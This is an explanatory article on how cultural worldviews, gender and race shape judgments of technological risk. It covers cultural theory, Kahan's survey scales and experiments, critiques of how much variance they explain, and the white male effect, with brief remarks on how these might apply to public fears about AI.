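# Cultural worldviews, gender and group identity in judgments of AI danger

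## Risk perception and the four cultural worldviews

Risk perception is how dangerous a person judges a hazard to be, as measured by surveys. Research on it grew out of disputes in the 1970s between experts and much of the public over the safety of nuclear reactors and other technologies. Psychologists studied which features of a hazard frighten people in general, while the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why some people fear a hazard that others don't. In their cultural theory of risk, people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Later researchers built survey scales from this theory and applied them to climate change, guns and many other hazards.

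Artificial intelligence is a newer case, and a difficult one, because "danger" can mean two things. A person can worry about AI in general, for example about jobs or privacy, without believing that it could cause human extinction or escape human control. A group may therefore differ from others in its general worry about AI but not in this belief.

The psychologists' approach explains part of the pattern. Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that experts rated a technology's risk by the number of deaths they expected from it, as recounted in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996). Laypeople also cared whether those at risk had chosen the exposure, whether the harm would be immediate or delayed, and whether many people would die together. This is why the average citizen can fear a nuclear plant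 more than a car. But the early studies averaged scores across whole samples, so they could not explain why two citizens disagree about the same plant.

A survey by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues in the Cultural Cognition Project is strong evidence that ignorance alone does not sustain the dispute over climate change. They gave 1,500 American adults 22 questions on science and numerical reasoning and asked how much risk they saw in climate change. The less concerned respondents averaged 12.6 correct answers and the more concerned 12.3. High scorers saw more risk than low scorers among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but less risk among people who favoured ranked roles and self-reliance. The two groups disagreed most among the respondents who did best on the test. One survey cannot show that knowledge itself drives people apart, since those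 who already care about the argument may read more science.

### What a risk question measures

When someone reports that one group "fears" a technology more than another group does, they may be relying on any of several kinds of survey question. Pollsters may ask people how worried they are, have them rate the hazard on a scale from harmless to extremely dangerous, or have them estimate a probability, such as a 5% chance of a serious accident within twenty years. Some ask people to weigh the technology's risks against its benefits, and others ask whether government should regulate it more strictly.

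A person's answer to one of these questions may not predict their answers to the others. Two neighbours of a chemical works may both put the chance of a leak at 5%, yet only one of them worries about it. A third neighbour thinks the works is dangerous but earns a living there, and judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A fourth expects a leak but opposes new rules because he thinks inspectors are useless. So if men and women differ in how much they worry, for instance, that is only weak evidence that they would give different probabilities.

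In *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) asked 1,022 people three questions about each of 20 hazards: whether it endangered them or their relatives, how much risk remained after existing safety measures, and how urgent it was, given the cost, to strengthen those measures. Answers to the three questions were mostly correlated, but they diverged for some hazards.

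Kahan takes this kind of overlap much further. He often relies on one question, which he calls the "industrial strength" measure and which a Cultural Cognition Project (2011) post describes. Respondents rate how much risk something "poses to human health, safety, or prosperity", from 0 (no risk at all) to 10 (extreme risk). In a later post for the project, he prefers a scale from 0 to 7 because each step can have its own label, and ten meaningful labels are hard to invent.

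Kahan defends this blunt question with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In his climate survey, the single rating correlated at between 0.75 and 0.87 with answers to three narrower questions: whether the earth is warming, whether humans cause it, and whether inaction will have bad consequences for people. All the items together had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. Alpha indicates how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.70 as good. He concludes that one general feeling, almost a "yay" or a "boo", underlies all the answers, and that people who read much into small differences in wording are probably interpreting noise.

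He cautions that an average of 5.7 or 7.1 has little meaning in itself, so only comparisons between groups are useful. He also says the measure works only where people hold a real attitude. He thinks they have one about climate change but not about genetically modified food, and the Cultural Cognition Project (2013) adds nanotechnology as another topic on which they don't, since most people have not heard of it.

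Both conditions matter for AI, as does a gap in the evidence. None of Kahan's three climate questions required a probability estimate. If his account applies to AI, groups that worry more about AI should also rate extinction as more likely. Where they do not, either the single feeling does not extend to judgments of how likely extinction is, or people have no settled attitude to AI extinction for a survey to measure.

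### Grid, group and the four ways of life

Douglas's account of modern risk grew out of her work on taboo. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) describes one of her examples, the Hima people of Uganda, who believed that cattle would sicken and die if women came into contact with them. The danger was real, since cattle do sicken and die, but the belief blamed it on a breach of the division between men's and women's roles and so helped to keep that division in place. Douglas thought that modern societies treat reactors and carcinogens in much the same way. In her view, people face more dangers than they can attend to, and they pick out the ones that let them blame conduct they already dislike.

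Wildavsky asked her to apply this idea to the United States, and they published the result as *Risk and Culture* in 1982. They wanted to explain why Americans, who were living longer than before, had come to feel more at risk in the late 1960s and 1970s. They argued that markets and large hierarchies, which they called the "centre" of American life, had lost public trust through the Vietnam War and Watergate, while small voluntary groups at the "border" had gained influence. A voluntary group of equals has no ranks to reward loyalty and little to stop members from leaving, but the greater the danger from outside, the more reason they have to stay. In their account, environmental groups dwelt on small chances of catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident, partly because such dangers held the groups together.

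A belief may be useful to a group, but that does not explain how any one member comes to hold it. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* proposes that the psychological processes Slovic's school had described work differently in people with different values. Kahan calls this version of the theory cultural cognition. Its researchers measure worldviews by survey and test the psychology linking them to beliefs about risk. A belief can be useful to a group and still be true. Douglas complained that readers took her to be denying that risks are real, when her subject was how people select and interpret them.

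The best-known part of the theory is a pair of dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is how much belonging to a bounded group shapes a person's choices. Grid is how much rules and assigned roles determine what a person may do. In her 2003 essay *Being Fair to Hierarchists*, Douglas writes that grid works through regulation and group through moral pressure from other members. In a high-grid setting, custom settles what people eat, how they dress and where they live. Her example of a hierarchical home comes from working-class London in the 1950s, where women kept men out of the kitchen and men kept women out of the pub. In an individualist home nothing is fixed, and even the children compete for seats and control of the television.

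Each combination of high and low gives a way of life and a worldview, which is a preference about how society should be ordered. Other cultural theorists added a view of nature to match each way of life.

| Way of life | Grid | Group | Dangers that stand out | Picture of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Crime and other threats to social order | Robust, within limits |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Pollution, nuclear power, irreversible global catastrophe | Fragile |
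| Individualist | Low | Low | Regulation and other limits on free exchange | Resilient |
| Fatalist | High | Low | None in particular | Capricious |

The four worldviews lead people to respond differently to a warning that a proposed nuclear plant is dangerous. Hierarchists trust the authorities who license and run the plant, so they hear the warning as an accusation against those authorities. For egalitarians, the warning fits their view of the plant as a secretive, centralised institution that concentrates power and answers to nobody. Individualists are slow to accept the warning because they expect people who do to demand restrictions on industry. Fatalists live under rules that others made and have no group to fight alongside, so they see little point in precautions whether or not the plant is dangerous.

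Individualists and hierarchists agree here for different reasons, and they can disagree on another issue. Douglas imagines a town meeting about a road through an old residential district. Individualists want the road because it would make the journey faster. Hierarchists oppose it to protect the old streets, and egalitarians side with them because they disapprove of fast-paced living.

So the prediction for any new hazard depends on what the hazard stands for, and this is where the theory is most vulnerable. Douglas expected hierarchists to favour gun control because they love order, but Kahan and his co-author Donald Braman found that in the United States they tended to oppose it. Kahan replies to this sort of objection that a hazard takes its meaning from local history, so there is no reason for guns to mean the same in England and America. That is reasonable, but a researcher who sees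 the results first can nearly always find a meaning to fit them. AI could stand for a few rich companies gaining power, which should alarm egalitarians, or for an upheaval in established roles and authority, which should worry hierarchists. The theory can be fairly tested only if the researcher commits to one reading before looking at the data.

### From theory to survey scales

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, was the first to try to measure worldviews with a questionnaire. Wildavsky and Dake's *Theories of Risk Perception* (1990) gave an early account of the work. Dake took items on political attitudes from two existing opinion surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents and used them to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. He added a fatalism scale in 1992. Respondents state how much they agree with each item, and the researcher combines the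 answers into a score.

Kahan points to two faults in this method. The first is that the items on each scale often correlate weakly with one another. In the French survey, which used five translated items per worldview, Brenot and colleagues got alphas of only 0.44 for egalitarianism, 0.56 for fatalism, 0.57 for individualism and 0.60 for hierarchy. The second fault is logical, because a separate scale for each worldview allows one person to score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory then makes no clear prediction about what that person will fear.

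Kahan's group therefore replaced the four scales with two. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale represents grid and runs from approval of ranked social roles to a preference for equality. The individualism–communitarianism scale represents group and runs from self-reliance and free markets to collective responsibility. Every respondent gets one score on each scale. The full versions have 13 and 17 items. Later short versions have six items each, with alphas of 0.84 for hierarchy–egalitarianism and 0.76 for individualism–communitarianism in American samples.

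| Scale | Example item |
|---|---|
| Dake, hierarchy | "I think I am stricter about right and wrong than most people." |
| Dake, egalitarianism | "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today." |
| Dake, individualism | "Private profit is the main motive for hard work." |
| Dake, fatalism | "Cooperating with others rarely works." |
| Kahan, hierarchical pole | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
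| Kahan, egalitarian pole | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Kahan, individualist pole | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Kahan, communitarian pole | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

The change of scales also changed the vocabulary, which can confuse a reader who moves between studies. Douglas's "egalitarian", low on grid and high on group, is Kahan's "egalitarian communitarian". Her "hierarchist" is his "hierarchical communitarian", and her "individualist" is his "egalitarian individualist". The fatalist's corner, high on grid and low on group, becomes "hierarchical individualist", and its typical member is no longer a resigned outsider. Kahan's example is the cowboy of the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch and rules firmly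 over everyone on it. In Kahan's data, hierarchical individualists see the least risk in climate change, although they occupy the corner where Douglas placed people with no strong view.

Because the two scales are continuous, researchers can also test for an interaction effect, where the influence of one trait depends on the level of another. For example, hierarchy might lower concern about a technology a great deal among individualists but hardly at all among communitarians.

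Douglas objected to how Kahan and Braman applied her idea in their early gun study. They had identified hierarchists through existing survey items on race, sex, the military and capital punishment, which she said simply recorded bigotry. "Somebody here doesn't like hierarchists," she wrote. She thought a fair set of items would cover tradition, authority, the division of labour and care for the group's members. Her criticism still partly applies to the later scale, in which nine of the 13 items concern race, sex or gender roles. Researchers who use that scale to explain why men and women, or white and Black respondents, rate a hazard differently are using a measure that already includes part of what separates the groups.

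The individualism–communitarianism scale has a similar problem with policy, because 11 of its 17 items mention government. If individualists oppose regulating a technology, that finding partly repeats their answers about government in general. A risk rating that doesn't mention government is a cleaner test.

Researchers also disagree about whether a questionnaire can capture a worldview. Steve Rayner, another cultural theorist, argued that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move between home, office and committee room. Tansey and O'Riordan lean towards this position and object to sorting individuals into types. Kahan answers that the long-running disputes over climate change involve people with fairly stable beliefs. He suggests that settling the question would require moving people at random between settings to see whether their fears changed,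 and he knew of nobody who had tried this.

### Effect size and variance explained

Two statistics recur in this research, and an example with invented numbers shows how they relate. Suppose equal numbers of egalitarians and individualists rate a technology from 0 to 10. The egalitarians average 7.0 and the individualists 6.0. In both groups the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person's answer from the group's average, is 2.5. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

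*d* = (7.0 − 6.0) / 2.5 = 0.4

By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that about 66% of egalitarians give a higher rating than the average individualist, and that a randomly chosen egalitarian will be more worried than a randomly chosen individualist about 61% of the time.

Variance explained is the share of the total variance in answers that group membership accounts for. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the variance within each group is 2.5², or 6.25. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of 6.5, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, for a total variance of 6.5. Group membership therefore explains 0.25 / 6.5, or about 4%, of the variance. The other 96% is disagreement among people who share a worldview. The variance explained by a correlation is its square, so the correlations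 of 0.75 to 0.87 that Kahan reported explain between 56% and 76% of the variance.

Marris and colleagues surveyed 201 people in Norfolk, England, and found that worldviews explained at most 14% of the variance in risk perceptions. That is a larger effect than the percentage suggests, because two groups of equal size would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce it. Even with a gap that large, many individualists would be more worried than the average egalitarian.

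Polls seldom report either statistic. They usually give the percentage of each group above some line, such as "very concerned", so the same *d* can produce different gaps depending on where the line falls. In the invented survey, about 58% of egalitarians and 42% of individualists would rate the technology above 6.5, a gap of 16 points. About 27% and 16% would rate it above 8.5. That gap is only 11 points, but egalitarians would outnumber individualists in this most worried group by about five to three.

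## How well worldviews predict fear of a technology

Dake's early results looked like strong support for cultural theory. He correlated Californian respondents' scores on his worldview scales with their ratings of 36 "concerns about society today", which ranged from inflation to the dangers of nuclear energy. Egalitarians tended to worry more than others about technology and the environment, while hierarchists and individualists worried less. Dake also reported that his scales predicted people's concerns better than political attitudes did.

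But he published only the statistically significant correlations and left out several hazards that had no significant link to any worldview. A significant correlation is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can still be tiny, because a large sample makes even a weak link detectable.

### The dispute over variance

In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reported that these scales explained about 5% of the variance in risk perception across the mainly European studies he had reviewed. In France, Brenot and colleagues found 6% at most. Some defenders of the theory blamed unreliable scales, since random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures. When Sjöberg corrected for that error, the figure rose only to 7%.

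Most of the European researchers had used a British version of the scales, so the adaptation might have been at fault. Sjöberg therefore gave Dake's original American items to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated Dake's 36 concerns from 1 to 7 and the risk from each of 51 hazards from 0 to 100. Dake had never asked his respondents to rate risk. Sjöberg also measured political attitudes, trust in the officials who handle such problems and dissatisfaction with everyday life, and calculated each person's "sensitivity", their average rating of all the other items on the list.

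| What Sjöberg used to predict the answers | Average variance explained, 36 concerns | Average variance explained, 51 risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's three worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, dissatisfaction and sensitivity | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Trust, dissatisfaction, sensitivity and worldviews | 39.5% | 48.7% |

The correlations closely matched Dake's in direction, so the pattern he had found was real, but it was weak, especially when people rated risks directly. The best predictor of how dangerous someone rated a hazard was how dangerous they rated other hazards. Once Sjöberg accounted for that, worldviews added less than one percentage point to the variance explained in risk ratings.

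Even the 9.3% for concerns is probably too high. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice, one of the strongest links in the survey, but Dake's egalitarianism scale includes the statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem, so respondents were in effect answering the same question twice. The scale's items on American interference abroad and the misuse of scientific knowledge also overlap with the concerns. There is less overlap with concern about the dangers of technology, where egalitarianism correlated at 0.36 and so explained 13% of the variance.

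Sjöberg also objected that the worldview scales mostly measured politics. Their correlations with the 36 concerns rose and fell almost exactly in step with those of a liberal–conservative scale. He concluded that "Cultural Theory simply is wrong." That goes further than his data, since 141 church members, of whom 79% were college graduates and about 60% called themselves liberal, are a poor sample of Americans. A theory can also be right about who worries more even if it explains little of how much any one person worries.

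The pooled evidence supports this more moderate reading. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results from 15,660 respondents. Perceived environmental risk correlated at 0.25 with egalitarianism, −0.18 with hierarchism and −0.17 with individualism. Its correlation with fatalism, 0.03, was not significant. The signs all match Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, but egalitarianism accounts for only about 6% of the variance in perceived risk, hierarchism and individualism for about 3% each, and fatalism for about 0.1%. The size of the correlations also varied with the hazard, the scale used and the survey location.

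When the same Americans answer two newer sets of questions, Kahan's and a refined version of Dake's, their scores agree only moderately, and neither set predicts their fears consistently better than the other. Kahan reports that his scales predict beliefs about guns, abortion and environmental hazards better than education, income, personality type or ideology do. But all of those are weak predictors in most surveys, so it isn't hard to outperform them.

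### When a small correlation matters

If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of the more egalitarian half of the public would rate environmental risks above the median, against 42% of the less egalitarian half. That gap would be visible in an opinion poll.

Kahan usually compares people who are both hierarchical and individualist with people who are both egalitarian and communitarian, and reports how far apart their views are. One could reply to Sjöberg that worldviews may explain little of the variance across a whole population even when the committed groups that carry on a public dispute differ widely. Sjöberg had already answered this argument when others made it, saying that a researcher can always find an "effect" by choosing groups that are extreme enough. He is right that the choice of groups affects the size of the gap. A gap between two opposed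 groups is informative about the public as a whole only if we also know roughly how many people belong to each.

How well political outlook predicts perceived risk depends on which hazards a researcher averages together. Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* plots the two against each other for nine hazards, using his 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans. The correlations were between −0.50 and −0.65 for global warming, private gun ownership and fracking, with conservatives seeing less risk. They were between −0.11 and 0.04 for nanotechnology, genetically modified food, artificial food colourings, artificial sweeteners, radio waves from mobile phones and the magnetic fields around power lines.

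Political outlook explained 25% to 42% of the variance for three hazards and about 1% or less for the other six. The average over all nine is 11%, which is close to Sjöberg's figure for concerns, but none of the nine hazards is near that average. At a correlation of −0.65, about 73% of the more liberal half of the public would rate global warming above the median, compared with 27% of the more conservative half.

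These plots use party and ideology rather than the worldview scales, so they cannot show that worldviews would predict fear equally well. But they do make the average a poor way to judge the theory, because whether values predict fear depends on the hazard. A researcher therefore needs a way to know beforehand which hazards will divide people.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology involves making and using materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, which can behave very differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Kahan's group was able to study it before the public had argued about it. Polls had found that the few people who claimed to know about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators therefore expected the public to favour it more as they learned about it. Kahan and his co-authors tested this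 "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

The researchers recruited about 1,850 Americans and first asked what they already knew about nanotechnology. Some 80% had heard little or nothing about it. Even so, according to a research brief by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), 90% were immediately willing to say whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The researchers attribute this to a fast emotional reaction of the kind people have to most hazards.

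The experimenters gave some participants a balanced account of possible risks and benefits, gave others no further information, and asked all of them whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Without the account, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians said they did. Among participants who had read it, the share was 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians.

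These percentages are a statistical model's predictions for people with each combination of values, so they show the contrast between opposite types, not an even split in the public. The experiment is still better evidence than a survey, because the researchers controlled who read what and most participants had no strong earlier opinion to defend. People who had barely heard of nanotechnology read the same words and reached opposite conclusions, in line with how people of their outlook generally see technological risk.

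Kahan also found out why the familiarity hypothesis had seemed plausible. Participants who said they knew a lot about nanotechnology were also relaxed about other risks, including nuclear power, mad cow disease, genetically modified food, the internet and guns. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to make a person less afraid of guns. A better explanation is that people who are both hierarchical and individualist tend to see little risk in technology, and they were also more likely than others to have read about nanotechnology.

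Americans did not go on to divide over nanotechnology as people in the experiment had. By the time Kahan made his nine plots, about 2,000 consumer products containing nanomaterials had come on to the market, and environmental activists had been warning of the danger for a decade. More than 75% of Americans still said they knew little or nothing about the subject, and their view of its risks was almost unrelated to their politics. The experiment showed that people can divide sharply over nanotechnology when they read a balanced account of it, but so far most Americans have had no occasion to read one.

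### Scientific knowledge and the climate divide

In Kahan's climate survey, the people who scored highest on scientific knowledge and numerical skill disagreed most about climate risk. We would expect them to agree most if the disagreement came from some people not understanding the science. Across all 1,540 respondents, perceived climate risk correlated at only −0.05 with scientific knowledge and −0.09 with numerical skill, because the trends in the two cultural groups ran in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. The survey found a similar pattern for nuclear power.

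Kahan's group has found this pattern several more times. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Science literacy & cultural polarization* describes a later survey of 2,000 Americans in which people who knew more about science were more divided over climate change and fracking (extracting gas or oil by fracturing rock). They were also more divided over legalising marijuana, though in that case the divide was between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. The results for legalising prostitution were similar, except that the gap may have narrowed among the highest scorers. The Project also cites studies from 2012, 2015 and 2016 in which the people most inclined to slow, effortful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns.

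All of these studies are by Kahan and his collaborators and use American respondents and related measures, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent replications. *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?*, a meta-analysis of attitudes to nuclear energy, found that knowledge, trust, education and sex were all substantially related to public acceptance, and that perceptions of risk varied with the country and the period. These pooled results could hide opposite trends within cultural groups, but they are also a reason not to assume that the American pattern for nuclear power holds everywhere.

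The meaning of this pattern is also debatable. Kahan argues that knowledgeable people use their ability to find and defend evidence that suits their group. He writes in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that beliefs about a contested risk serve two purposes, learning what science knows and expressing who one is. A more charitable explanation is that people who read a lot, and who reasonably trust different sources, will end up further apart than people who read nothing. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether people reasoned carefully from different starting points or skilfully defended their group's position.

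Neither explanation implies that knowledge always increases disagreement. When the Cultural Cognition Project plotted the perceived risks of genetically modified food and childhood vaccination, the gap between cultural groups was small, and in both groups people who knew more science generally saw less risk.

### Why genetically modified food does not divide Americans

Kahan accuses his own field of "ignoring the denominator". Researchers pick the few issues that bitterly divide the public and look for what they have in common, without checking whether the many uncontroversial issues share it. Several popular explanations of public controversy fail this check. Ignorance and gut feeling, for example, are not enough to cause controversy, because medical X-rays are not politically contested even though radiation makes people uneasy and about half of Americans wrongly believe, or guess, that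 atoms are smaller than electrons.

Genetically modified food is his main counterexample to the idea that organised misinformation is enough. Opponents have campaigned against it in the United States for about twenty years, although the National Research Council concluded that it is as safe as conventional food. Supporters of compulsory labels spent $25 million on referendums in Oregon, Washington and California, and lost them all. California's voters rejected labelling in the same year that they chose Barack Obama over Mitt Romney by twenty percentage points. Congress later barred states from requiring their own labels on packages.

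A lost referendum on food labels is weak evidence about fear, because a voter can worry about a food and still think a label isn't worth having. Kahan's survey evidence is more persuasive. Fewer than half of Americans knew that genetically modified foods were already in the shops, though he says about 75% of products there contain them, and only a quarter thought they had ever eaten any. When pollsters asked who should decide how to regulate these foods, people said they would rather leave it to the experts. In his 2014 data, liberals and conservatives rated the risk of these foods almost identically.

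A correlation near zero between worldview and fear of a technology means only that worry does not follow political lines. Both sides may be equally anxious or equally indifferent, so worldviews can be useless for predicting who fears a technology even when many people fear it.

Kahan's group proposes that people divide by worldview once a risk becomes one of the "badges of membership in and loyalty to important affinity groups". Most people cannot check the science of a hazard, so they rely on knowing whom to believe, and on most subjects the people around them agree. Once a position on a technology marks a person as belonging to one side, they get conflicting signals about whom to believe. An ordinary citizen can also lose friends over their opinion on climate change, even though that opinion has no effect on the climate.

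The claim that groups disagree about a technology because it has come to stand for one group against another is circular if their disagreement is the only evidence of this. Researchers can avoid the problem by changing what the technology stands for and measuring whether opinions change. Kahan describes two such experiments.

The more direct of the two concerned a vaccine against HPV, the human papillomavirus, a very common sexually transmitted infection that can cause cervical cancer. Public health officials recommend vaccinating girls by the age of 12, and several American states had proposed requiring the vaccine for school attendance. The researchers divided 1,500 Americans into three groups. One group read no arguments, the second read balanced arguments about whether the vaccine was safe, and the third read the same arguments attributed to invented professors. Earlier tests had established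 which values people inferred from each professor's photograph and list of books. One professor's list included a book on sexism, racism and homophobia, and another's included a book on the "war on American manhood".

Hierarchical individualists already saw more risk in the vaccine than egalitarian communitarians did, and the balanced arguments widened the gap. It widened further when each argument came from the professor people would expect to make it. When the professors swapped sides, participants heard the argument they disliked from someone who seemed to share their values. The gap then shrank, and individualists and communitarians switched positions. The gap was also smaller when the professors on both sides were equally close to the participants in outlook, or equally distant from them.

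In the other experiment, two groups of participants read a newspaper article about a scientific panel's finding that humans were warming the planet, with catastrophic consequences ahead. In one version the panel recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other it recommended lifting restrictions on nuclear power. Hierarchists and individualists were more likely to believe the finding when the panel recommended nuclear power. The proposed remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so their response must have depended on what accepting the finding seemed to commit them to.

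Both experiments support Kahan's condition, but they show only that a few paragraphs can change questionnaire answers, not why a real controversy began. The nanotechnology experiment fits the condition less well. Its participants split after reading balanced information about a technology that had no partisan history and, as far as Kahan describes, no advocates from either side. Perhaps the risks and benefits reminded them of older environmental disputes. If that is enough, a technology can begin to divide people without first becoming a badge of group identity, provided it resembles something that already is one.

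The condition also works better for explaining a controversy than for forecasting one. Kahan contrasts the HPV vaccine with the hepatitis B vaccine. The American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed both, but American states readily added only the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements. In hindsight, it is easy to see how a vaccine for girls against a sexually transmitted infection led to an argument about sexual morals. Predicting whether a new technology will become controversial in a similar way requires looking at who is promoting it, who is attacking it and what people will think they are conceding if they admit it is dangerous.

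### The scales outside the United States

Kahan developed his scales by interviewing Americans over several years, and he expects direct translations to perform poorly. One item is the statement that "criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks", and he sees no reason why a Swede or a Brazilian would understand it as an American does. He thinks researchers in other countries should write local questions that measure the same underlying preferences.

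Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, developed worldview scales for the United Kingdom, where the American scales had been less consistent and had predicted fears less well. He wrote new items, tested them in interviews and a pilot survey, and then gave the remaining items to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people. The final scales, with nine items for hierarchy and six for individualism, broadly predicted risk perceptions in the directions he had expected.

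Lord then tried to test whether worldviews cause fears or merely accompany them. He reminded some of 594 participants of their own deaths, which psychologists think makes people hold more tightly to whichever values are on their minds. He also prompted them to think about equality, hoping to make them more egalitarian. Their worldview scores and judgments of risk were no different from those of the control group. Because their worldviews didn't change, the experiment couldn't test whether such a change would affect judgments of risk. In the nanotechnology and vaccine experiments, researchers varied the information people received and compared people whose worldviews were already formed. The claim that worldviews cause fear therefore still rests on correlations.

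In Seoul, wording was not the only problem with the worldview questions. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,374 Seoul residents with 558 people in Arkansas, using 12 statements, three for each of Douglas's worldviews. The hierarchism statements had an alpha of 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, where they barely measured a single trait. Seoul residents who agreed that the best way to get ahead is to do as you are told also tended to agree with the individualist statements.

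The links between worldviews and environmental concern also differed. The table shows the change in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, associated with a one-unit rise in each worldview score, adjusted for age, sex, education and income.

| Worldview | Arkansas | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | +0.81 | +0.32 |
| Individualism | −0.36 | +0.21 |
| Hierarchism | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.44 |
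| Fatalism | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Egalitarians were more concerned in both places, which agrees with the meta-analysis. Individualists were less concerned in Arkansas but more concerned in Seoul, where hierarchism was also more strongly associated with concern than egalitarianism was. The hierarchism scale was so unreliable in Seoul that its coefficient deserves little weight, but the individualism scale was equally reliable in both samples, so poor measurement does not obviously explain the change of sign for individualism. Perhaps, as Kahan's condition would suggest, caring about the environment has not become an anti-business position in Seoul. The surveys were also more than three years apart (winter 2015–16 in Arkansas, 2019 in Korea), so place was not the only difference.

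Results from China pose another problem for Kahan's two-scale design. Xue, Hine and colleagues, in *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, gave both Dake's and Kahan's items to 515 residents of Beijing, and the answers formed four separate dimensions instead of two. Kahan's decision to replace four scales with two may suit Americans better than it suits people elsewhere.

The widest comparison, *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, does not use these scales. It draws on a poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, who said how likely they thought various everyday harms were and whether they had experienced them. People in more individualistic countries saw less risk, even after the researchers controlled for personal experience of those harms. This matches the American finding that individualists worry less, but a pattern across countries need not hold among people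 within one country. In Seoul, for example, individualists were more concerned about the environment than other residents. Individualistic countries may also differ in wealth, policing or public health, any of which could make life feel safer. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing first- and second-generation immigrants according to the culture their families came from, and found a similar but weaker pattern. Because these immigrants lived outside the institutions of their families' home countries, the weaker result is probably a better guide to how much of the difference is due to culture.

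## The white male effect and identity-protective cognition

In the United States, sex and race predict fear of many hazards about as well as worldviews do. White men rate most hazards as less risky than women and non-white men do, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Kahan thinks worldviews cause this pattern, and that white men as a group seem less afraid only because some of them play down risks to defend their way of life. If he is right, a gap between men and women in a survey may not reflect a general difference between the sexes.

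### How the effect came to light

Paul Slovic and his colleagues found the white male effect without looking for it. In *Risky Business*, the science journalist Ruth Bennett quotes Slovic as saying that they "just happened to run the data by race and gender".

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) reported the results of a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking Americans, conducted between November 1992 and January 1993 with a response rate of about 51%. Respondents rated the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides in food, cigarettes, AIDS, suntanning, and storms and floods.

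| Group | Respondents | Average rating over 25 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 616 | 2.8 |
| White women | 659 | 3.1 |
| Non-white men | 97 | 3.1 |
| Non-white women | 117 | 3.3 |

White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women and non-white women for all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than non-white men for 20 of them. The correlation between being a white man and giving low ratings was 0.33, which explains about 11% of the variance. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.7, larger than most of the worldview effects in the surveys that Sjöberg reviewed. The correlation fell only to 0.31 when Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, age, political orientation, children in the household and two attitudes.

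The researchers were also struck that non-white men and women gave similar ratings, differing significantly only on stress. That finding is less certain because non-white women still gave higher ratings on average, and with so few respondents the survey could easily have missed a gap half as large as the one between white men and white women.

Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, repeated the exercise with 1,204 adults and a broader sample of non-white Americans. Respondents rated 13 activities and technologies for the danger to themselves and their families, and 27 hazards for the danger to the public. According to Bennett, women and non-white respondents gave higher ratings on every question about themselves and their families and nearly every question about the public.

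Part of this pattern may not be specific to white men. In the 2000 survey, Asian men perceived certain risks much as white men did, and in a 2003 survey, Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks low. An explanation that depends on being white would also have to account for these two groups.

### The least worried white men

Many white men in the 1994 survey were as worried as anyone else. To find out who was producing the gap, Flynn and colleagues started with the white man who had the lowest average rating and worked upwards, setting men aside until the average for the remaining white men matched the average for everyone else. They had to set aside 246 of the 616, or 40%. (Finucane and colleagues later put the share at 30%.)

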